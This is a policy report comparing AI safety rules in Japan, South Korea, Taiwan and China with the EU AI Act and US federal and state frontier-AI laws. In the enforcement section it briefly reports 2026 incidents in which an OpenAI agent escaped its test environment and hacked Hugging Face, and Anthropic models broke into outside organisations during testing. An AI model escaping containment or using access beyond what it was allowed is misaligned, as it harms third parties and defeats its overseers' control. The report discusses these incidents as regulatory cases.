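# East Asian states and the making of international AI safety rules

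## What are AI safety rules, and how can engagement in shaping them be measured?

AI safety rules are laws, standards and commitments meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether through misuse or loss of human control. International work on them gathered pace in 2023, when a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced a declaration on the risks of the most capable systems. A summit in Seoul in 2024 added voluntary commitments from companies, and a third followed in Paris in 2025. Accounts of this history usually centre on the United States and the European Union (EU), and describe Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China, if at all, as following rules other governments wrote. Whether this is accurate depends largely on what counts as a safety rule and what counts as taking part.

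### The basic terms

An AI safety rule might require a developer to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Much of what is called AI regulation deals with other matters. Data protection law governs personal information, and copyright law determines whose works a developer may train on. Content rules govern what a system may produce. Nikkei Asia's *From China to Singapore, Asia's AI policy "gaps" pose headaches for business* (2024) describes Chinese guidelines that covered topics from deepfakes to the need for AI to promote socialist values.

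One statute can contain several of these kinds of rule. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists copyright compliance among the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, along with extra duties for models that present "systemic risk". Only the extra duties are safety rules in the sense used here, so a simple count of AI laws mixes safety rules with other kinds.

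A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and firms can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains such models at or near the highest capability yet reached. "Near" has no exact cutoff, but it includes the leading Chinese developers. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, and they name Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba alongside the better-known DeepSeek.

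Many lawmakers who want to regulate only frontier developers have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a standard model, engineers estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

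Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can work it out before training starts, but it is only a stand-in for capability. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) of the British consultancy Oxford Insights observe that DeepSeek gained prominence through careful redesign rather than sheer computing power.

A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce. For example, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places risk-monitoring and transparency duties on frontier developers and sets fines of up to US$1 million. Soft law means guidelines, codes and declarations that carry no legal penalty. The AI guides of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, are soft law because CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* describes them as non-binding and without any enforcement mechanism.

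Classifying AI safety rules by whether a parliament passed them would be a mistake, because a statute can work much like a guideline for developers. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is an example. It relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and Prabhakar and colleagues find no penalties in it for private firms.

### Four states that do not form a bloc

"East Asian states" here means Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. Other writers define the region differently. In 2022, Oxford Insights counted 17 countries in East Asia, including Singapore and Papua New Guinea, and commentary on "Asia" often includes India, Australia and New Zealand. Accurate statements about Asia may therefore contain very little information about these four.

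The four also do not act from a common position. Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States, and in 2025 both signed technology agreements with Washington that include closer work between AI standards bodies. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations. UN Geneva (2025) presented the General Assembly's September 2025 meeting on AI governance as the first at which all 193 member states would have a say.

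China is a rival of the United States and has its own frontier developers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* groups Japan and South Korea with Europe as middle powers, economies that have weight in AI policy but cannot match the United States or China across the whole chain from chips to applications. It warns that relying on American or Chinese AI could narrow their choices in defence, industry and politics, so part of the risk to Japan and South Korea comes from within East Asia.

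### Where the claim that Asia lags comes from

The claim emerged in mid-2023, while the EU was debating its AI Act. In June, The Diplomat's *Will Asia Follow the EU Artificial Intelligence Act or Forge Its Own* (2023) described Asian governments as largely taking a "wait-and-see approach". It drew a comparison with the EU's 2018 data protection regulation, which many Asian countries later imitated. In a July commentary for East Asia Forum, reprinted in Asia Times, the Taipei lawyer Seth Hays wrote that Asia had "both leaders and laggards" in AI regulatory governance and little practical alignment. He proposed a regional centre of excellence to remedy this.

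In his article, Hays groups China with the EU and the United States as the three powers that might set the benchmarks, and he worries about Asia's middle powers. His examples are ethics toolkits, data rules, indigenous rights over data, and Japan's 2018 copyright exception for AI training. He does not discuss catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

Hays relied on a single source for his ranking, the *Government AI Readiness Index 2022*, which Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues (2022) compiled for Oxford Insights. The index measures how ready each of 181 governments was to use AI in delivering public services. Its 39 indicators are grouped into ten dimensions, and the dimensions into three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The dimension closest to regulation, "governance and ethics", has five indicators: data protection law, cybersecurity, the legal framework's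 adaptability to digital business models, the existence of a national ethics framework, and accountability. None of these is an AI safety rule, and together they make up one twelfth of a country's score, because the government pillar averages four dimensions and the total averages three pillars.

The scores, out of 100, for the four states and some comparators were these:

| Country | Overall rank | Overall score | Government pillar |
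|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 85.72 | 86.21 |
| Singapore | 2 | 84.12 | 89.68 |
| South Korea | 6 | 76.76 | 86.82 |
| France | 7 | 75.78 | 83.04 |
| Japan | 9 | 75.25 | 81.22 |
| Taiwan | 14 | 72.78 | 77.40 |
| Germany | 15 | 72.64 | 75.22 |
| China | 17 | 70.84 | 78.75 |

Hays reported that Singapore ranked first for AI governance, while South Korea, Japan and Australia scored highly and China and Taiwan scored lower. Those tiers fit the index's government pillar, three quarters of which concerns AI strategy, digital capacity and adaptability. Rogerson and colleagues wrote that Singapore ranked lower on the index's narrower measure of governance and ethics, and needed more legislative work.

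The numbers also do not show East Asia behind the West. On the government pillar, South Korea finished slightly ahead of the United States, and all four East Asian states finished ahead of Germany. Household internet access and device prices lowered China's data and infrastructure score, which largely explains its modest overall rank. These measures are relevant to which states can deliver public services online, but they are almost worthless as evidence of which states regulate AI, let alone regulate it for safety.

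By 2024 the complaint had shifted to a lack of harmonisation. Nikkei Asia's article contrasted the EU's single act with Asia's patchwork of national policies, and suggested that a region without common rules could have less of a voice in the global debate. No single state could resolve that problem by legislating. The article also called China arguably the most proactive government in the region. Bailey and Huang, in *The EU and China Are Taking the Lead on AI Regulation*, instead described the United States as the country at risk of being left behind.

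Part of the claim is now out of date. "Wait and see" reasonably described Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei in mid-2023, but it no longer does. South Korea's National Assembly passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024. The act took effect in January 2026, which by Herald Business's reckoning made the country the second jurisdiction after the EU to enforce a comprehensive AI framework. Japan passed its promotion act in May 2025, and Taiwan's cabinet approved a draft basic act that August. One of the supposed front-runners still had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of 15 August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. How much the new East Asian laws require of a frontier developer is a separate question.

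Iida and colleagues broadened the index in its January 2026 edition, which uses 69 indicators to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. South Korea came 5th, China 8th, Japan 14th and Taiwan 31st. China had been 23rd a year earlier, but its rise probably reflects the new method at least as much as anything Beijing did. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher still, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. They also accept soft-law programmes as a legitimate alternative to legislation, which is sensible for their purpose but means that the overall rank cannot show which states impose binding rules on AI developers.

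### Four measures of engagement

A single score would hide important differences in how states engage. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that anyone measuring domestic policy should record legal force separately, because companies must obey a law but can ignore voluntary guidance, even when both deal with the same risk in similar detail. The same is true of international work, where a fine in Seoul and a paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies, can't be measured on one scale. Four separate measures show these differences better.

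Binding domestic rules are the easiest to check because statutes are public. A rule counts if it places a safety duty on developers of advanced AI that an authority can enforce. This measure can overstate the engagement of a government that passes laws but never enforces them. Prabhakar and colleagues say that they assess policy on paper and not its results.

Authorship of international texts means proposing, drafting or chairing the negotiation of documents that other states adopt. Japan did this in 2023 with the Hiroshima Process, which gave the G7 a set of principles and a voluntary code for developers. China issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which Iida and colleagues interpret as an attempt to shape norms, especially in the Global South. Authorship is harder to establish than legislation because a declaration is issued in the name of all the states that adopt it.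 Even when it is clear who wrote a text, few people may read it.

The United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) contains a well-known count of membership and attendance. It covers seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN system and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 were party to none. A slide presentation on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists the seven countries as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

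That list matches the G7's membership exactly, which suggests that the count partly reflects membership in the forums where such initiatives start. Because the count covers only non-UN initiatives, it leaves out whatever a state does inside the UN. Its eight groups add up to 193 countries, the UN's full membership, so it omits Taiwan rather than giving it a zero. A state can also attend a summit without signing its declaration, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in 2025.

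Technical work covers testing models, building evaluation methods and writing standards. Much of it is done by AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise government, usually without enforcement powers. According to Iida and colleagues, South Korea, Singapore, China and Japan all either belong to the international network of such institutes or have a national body that monitors AI risk. Technical work can have influence that does not show up in treaties. For example, the estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by some months rests in part on an assessment by a US government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and people use such estimates when arguing about what rules are needed. But an institute's existence is a poor guide to how much testing it does, and outsiders often cannot find out how much that is.

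Japan can look like a leader or a laggard, depending on whether states are ranked by their international work or by their statutes. It led the G7's Hiroshima Process and is the only East Asian state party to all seven initiatives in the UN count. But it ranks near the bottom on binding rules, and as of August 2026 its AI promotion act set no penalties for private developers. The United States is also party to all seven initiatives and has no comprehensive federal AI law, yet few people describe it as a follower.

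## What do the United States and the European Union require of advanced AI developers?

The EU has one statute for advanced AI models, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The United States has a few state laws, a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies, and a federal bill that Congress had not passed by the start of December 2026. Both the EU and the United States affect how developers behave in other countries, but through different mechanisms.

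### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the basic duties of anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market: write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. These duties took effect in August 2025. Safety duties are additional and apply only to models with "systemic risk".

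A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. Its developer must notify the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The deadline is early because large training runs take considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before its training ends.

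A developer can contest the presumption that a model past the threshold poses systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, describes the figure as an initial one that should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

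Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, contains the main safety duties. A developer must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must document those tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

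Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of risks developers must address includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, the manipulation of people, and threats to fundamental rights. Most people who work on AI safety would recognise the first few. Fundamental rights are a European addition, and they bring in harms such as discrimination that can be serious without being catastrophic.

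A company reading Article 55 alone would struggle to know how much testing is enough. The voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to it. Under the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers of systemic-risk models who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

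### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 7% maximum that press reports sometimes quote applies to other kinds of violation.

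The AI Office starts by requesting information under Article 91 and can test the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are inadequate. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

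The first difficult case under the EU's rules came almost immediately. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

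It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers think its research exemption covers testing, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its release. The lawyers' reading would leave a large gap, because an agent that escapes during testing can do damage before the model goes on sale.

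In November, the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also covers an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. As far as the public record goes, the Commission had not penalized anyone under these powers by late November.

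The staff overseeing these rules is small. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies ranging from new firms to OpenAI and DeepSeek. The open letter complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' declarations about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify them.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, delayed other parts of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models went ahead in August 2026.

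Critics of the Act tend to blur this distinction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that the Act has faltered through repeated delays and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The delays matter little for frontier models, but his worry about politics is more serious. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and, as Soares reports, warned that it would pay a very big price.

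### American rules

No general federal statute places safety duties on frontier developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed federal agencies to act on AI safety and security, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, released that July, contains more than 90 actions, which Prabhakar and colleagues describe as covering innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

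States have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers of such models with annual revenue over US$500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

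Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53's incident rules with the EU's. They found that SB 53 does not require developers to report near misses and has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A regulator might therefore never learn that an agent tried and failed to break out of a test, although a string of such failures would be a useful warning.

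Many Republicans in Washington, and much of the industry, want a single national rule in place of these state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. That effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

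The most serious federal proposal came that month from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast, their draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model would kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over US$1 billion, by helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully without real human oversight. Developers with over US$500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans, hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models.

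This draft went further on outside checking than Article 55, which requires evaluation but not by a licensed auditor. Its drafters split it up, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no part of the package had reached the House floor.

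The November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, changed the bill's prospects and perhaps its content. Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also mention wider incident reporting and new audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes as of 1 December, and the new Congress does not sit until January.

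On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. In form, it is closer to the company commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit than to SB 53.

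### How the rules reach other countries

The EU influences AI developers by controlling access to its market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer places a model on that market when it supplies the model there in the course of business, whether for payment or free of charge. The location of the company's headquarters does not matter, so a Chinese developer that gives its model away in Europe as part of its business can have the same duties as an American one that charges for it. The Commission also renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterms, and Uuk reports that it is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

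The reach of US rules depends more on where companies are based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so a state law can shape the safety practices behind models that people use in Tokyo or Taipei. The accord could have a similar effect if the companies follow it, but no foreign government can force them to.

The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. The June draft would have given it a legal basis and US$300 million over three years. Governments without frontier developers of their own have reason to pay attention to its methods because it works with the companies that build the models. The United States has also signed the technology agreements with Japan and South Korea described earlier, and in September 2026 it agreed to an AI dialogue with China. It has used diplomatic pressure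 against other governments' rules as well, including the threats over the Google fine.

### Does the EU's pull work for AI?

The EU's 2018 data protection regulation, the GDPR, is often cited as a precedent for the AI Act. Many companies adopted the GDPR's standards worldwide because running one system was cheaper than running two, a pattern known as the "Brussels Effect". Observers disagree about whether the AI Act will have the same effect.

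Christoph (2026), as summarized by Schwab and colleagues, argues that companies can limit compliance to one market more easily with AI rules than with the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, firms had to rebuild the systems that process and store personal data, and after that they had no economic reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, the expensive part is training the model, which can stay the same in every market. Only the documents around it need to change, so a company could give a German customer a full risk assessment and a Japanese customer the legal minimum at very little extra cost.

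Iradukunda (2025) takes the opposite view, which Schwab and colleagues also report, that the Code of Practice becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it because its safety measures apply to the model itself. For example, if a developer has trained its model to refuse requests for help with making a pathogen, selling a version with weaker safeguards outside Europe would mean training, testing and maintaining a second model. The developer will therefore probably sell the same model everywhere.

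They disagree less than they first appear to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may require changing the models themselves, provided the EU specifies what it wants early enough. This exception is important because frontier models are the main subject of AI safety rules. The paperwork argument is convincing for copyright summaries, but much less so for measures against weapons or loss of control.

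Iradukunda's argument also has limits. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests or checks on who is using an account, are separate from the model, so a company can apply them in one country and not in another. A developer can also release a model late in Europe, or never release it there. And some of the Act's benefits stay in Europe whatever the developer does. Testing a model to comply with the Act may make it safer for users in Japan, but the incident reports go to the AI Office, and the Japanese government has no right under the Act to see them.

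Comparing the same model's safeguards in different markets, before and after its developer signed the Code, would help settle the matter. It would still be hard to attribute any changes to the Code, since SB 53 and the companies' own policies encourage similar ones. For now, it seems reasonable to expect that changes to the model itself will reach other markets, and to doubt that much else will.

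Other legislatures could also copy the Act, and there is better evidence on whether they have. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, as of 30 July 2026. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, which is the part of the Act that matters most for safety.

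### How far the two diverge

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | US House draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP (rebuttable), or designated by the Commission | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue over US$500 million | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue over US$500 million |
| Harm in view | "Systemic risk", including threats to fundamental rights | "Catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over US$1 billion in damage |
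| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | US$1 million | US$1 million per violation per day |
| Status, early December 2026 | In force; Commission enforcing since August | In force | Under revision as the FRONTIER Act |

The difference in thresholds affects real models. By the estimate used earlier, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The EU would require its developer to evaluate the model and assess its risks, while California's SB 53 would require nothing. South Korea has chosen the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

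The penalties differ even more. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, while SB 53 caps fines at US$1 million. The two regimes also differ in which harms they cover. Gomez and colleagues found that neither "catastrophic risk" nor "critical safety incident" has a direct counterpart in EU law, so a company could have to report an event to one authority and not the other.

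The US and the EU have different requirements, so whether East Asian states are less engaged can depend on which of the two they are compared with. Japan is far behind the EU on binding rules, but not obviously behind the US federal government. South Korea has a compute threshold in force nationwide, which goes further than anything Congress has passed.

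## What do Japan, South Korea and Taiwan require?

As of August 2026, South Korea is the only one of the three whose law imposes safety duties on a company because of how powerful its model is. South Korean officials are still writing many of the rules needed to implement it. Japan's AI statute directs the government and leaves developers with voluntary guidelines. Taiwan has binding rules about some harmful uses of AI, but none that depends on a model's capabilities.

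### Japan's promotion act

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act sets national objectives and creates an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister, but it puts no obligations on developers (Haggard and McKinney, *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, 2026). Ministries supply the detail through guidance.

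If a ministry suspected that a new model could help someone build a weapon, it could use the Act to ask the developer what tests it had run, recommend further tests and make the matter public. If the developer refused to cooperate, the ministry could not use the Act to fine it or keep the model off the market.

On 23 December 2025, the Cabinet adopted a Basic Plan for AI under the Act. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the plan calls for the institute to roughly double in size immediately, for technical evaluation of AI models, and for a better understanding of the risks they pose. The government makes these commitments about its own work, and the plan requires nothing of developers.

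Two of Japan's ministries maintain the AI Guidelines for Business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026. Under the guidelines, AI developers, providers and users should each recognise the risks and voluntarily take suitable measures. For example, one appendix recommends that developers check training data for personal data, confidential information and copyrighted material. Much of the guidance is ordinary good practice, and only some of it concerns safety in the sense used here.

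Japan's guidance is hardest for companies to ignore when they sell to the government. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which companies that don't sell to the government can disregard. Its check sheets require verification before release and again after a major update to the model. The guideline also contains the only Japanese provisions Schwab and colleagues found on reporting serious AI incidents, one for public bodies and one for their suppliers.

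A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds, which the government issued as guidance without naming the supplier it had in mind, though everyone understood. If this is typical, a count of binding rules understates the pressure on companies in Japan. But this is only one interview, and the pressure the expert described works through bidding and procurement, so a Japanese firm that deals with the same ministry every year has more reason to comply than a developer in San Francisco that doesn't.

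### The Japanese safety institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute researches ways to evaluate AI, develops standards and works with similar bodies abroad. It sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, and takes direction from the Cabinet Office and other ministries. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. By its own count, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about 60 and the British AI Security Institute about 200. Even after doubling, the Japanese institute would have less than a third of the British institute's staff.

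Doubling may be slow since, according to the institute, people with AI skills are scarce and restrictions on how the state can treat civil servants make hiring harder. The institute also calls itself a "virtual organization" whose many partner bodies handle information under different rules, which makes quick responses difficult.

The institute defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security, and its publications are similarly broad. They include a manual for companies appointing a chief AI officer, a guidebook on data quality and, closer to this report's subject, a guide to red teaming (adversarial testing). In September 2025 the institute also released free software that companies can use to run the evaluations its guides describe.

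Japan's AI safety institute has done most of its documented work on testing models with other countries. It took part in joint exercises run by the international network of safety institutes, including one on how to evaluate models across languages. Testing across languages is useful work for Japan because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Japanese, and Haggard and McKinney point out that nearly all evaluation science has been developed in English. In October 2025, the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic.

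It is unclear how much frontier model testing the institute does by itself. Haggard and McKinney wrote in August 2026 that it "now conducts frontier model evaluations". The institute's report, published that March, lists developing in-house evaluation capabilities as a future direction. The institute may have begun its own evaluations in the months between, or Haggard and McKinney may mean the joint exercises. Either way, developers take part by agreement, and the institute has no power to make them change a model if a test goes badly.

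### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law is literally a "basic act", but CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, uses "framework act", following Korean guidelines. The Ministry of Science and ICT had to write an Enforcement Decree to supply the details. It missed its June 2025 deadline and published a first draft with 34 provisions that September, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Act and the final decree both took effect on 22 January 2026.

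South Korea's law regulates high-impact AI, high-performance AI and generative AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. High-impact AI means fully automated systems in sectors such as energy, transport and finance. In January the government said that no domestic service yet qualified. The rules on generative AI mostly require companies to tell users about it and to label what it produces. Only the rules on high-performance AI specifically target the most powerful models.

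The EU also has a compute threshold, and it is lower than Korea's. Asia News Network is therefore only partly right to say that this last category separates Korea from the EU, which it describes as focusing on risky applications.

#### Three conditions

The safety duties apply only to a system that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology, and is capable of serious and widespread effects. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, describes the last condition as a potential broad impact on fundamental rights. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* and the Korean news site Digital Today both stress that a system must meet all the conditions.

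Apart from the difference in numbers, Korea's threshold works quite differently from the EU's rebuttable presumption. Crossing it meets only the first of three conditions, and someone still has to establish the other two. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties could also dispute either of those.

The best models keep improving, so a system trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP might meet the state-of-the-art condition when its developer releases it but fail it two years later, even though it would be just as able to help someone make a weapon and probably cheaper to run. A model that matches the best ones with less computation would fail the first condition. Schwab and colleagues report a power to bring AI within the law's scope by designation, as in the EU, which may let officials deal with such cases.

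The severity condition leaves a lot to interpretation. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act names no catastrophic risk. It refers to matters such as critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but unlike the EU's list of risks, it does not mention loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. Deaths from an engineered pathogen would affect both public health and fundamental rights. But a Korean official has to interpret the Act's broad terms to cover weapons and loss of control, and a developer can't look up which dangers it must test for.

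#### What developers then owe

A developer whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The developer must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists user protection measures as a requirement.

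Whether the Act requires developers to test their models is harder to say. In their abstract, Schwab and colleagues find no such binding duty outside the EU, but in a later section they list Article 30 of the Korean Act and Article 55 of the EU Act as the only two binding provisions that impose one on the company that built the model. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) supports the abstract's version. It gives the title of Article 30 as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which sounds like help for companies that want certification, and the obligation to ensure safety is in Article 32. The Korean Act therefore seems only to imply a duty to test that the EU Act states explicitly. The practical difference may be small, because a developer could hardly assess the risks of a frontier model properly without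 testing it.

The Act applies to foreign companies when their conduct affects the Korean market. Larger ones without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* lists the draft decree's thresholds as total revenue of 1 trillion won, annual revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months. The safety duties depend on computation instead, so a company may need a representative without having any safety duties.

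#### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Only three kinds of violation carry it: failing to give users the required notice about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation. Breaking the safety duty isn't one of them, so the ministry could fine a developer that skipped its risk assessment only if the developer ignored an order to correct the violation.

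South Korea's government planned a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions under its AI Act, as CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* reports from Korean press coverage. Officials told journalists they might extend it. Without an extension, the earliest fines could come in late January 2027.

South Korea's safety duty is still binding, because the statute lets the ministry investigate and issue orders. But the fine is far too small to deter a frontier developer. California's maximum penalty is about fifty times as large, and the EU could fine a large company thousands of times as much. If the Korean law changes how developers behave, it will more likely be because they want good relations with the government, or don't want to be seen defying an order, than because they fear the fine.

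Judging by these laws, Haggard and McKinney exaggerate when they claim that for at least eighteen months "the most consequential decisions about AI governance" will come from Seoul and Tokyo. The EU began enforcing its duties on frontier models in the month their article appeared, while Korea had suspended its sanctions and Japan had none. They are more convincing on the narrower point that Korea's detailed rules were still open to influence, while the EU's Act no longer was.

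#### The missing incident reports

A Korean developer must watch for safety incidents and respond to them, but neither the Act nor the decree sets up a channel for reporting serious ones to the government. The only reporting provision Schwab and colleagues found is in guidelines for the financial sector, which ask companies to inform their supervisor immediately if an AI incident could grow into a systemic risk. The guidelines are voluntary and set no precise deadline and no consequence for failing to report. They apply only to banks and insurers that use AI, so they would not cover an OpenAI agent that broke out of a test.

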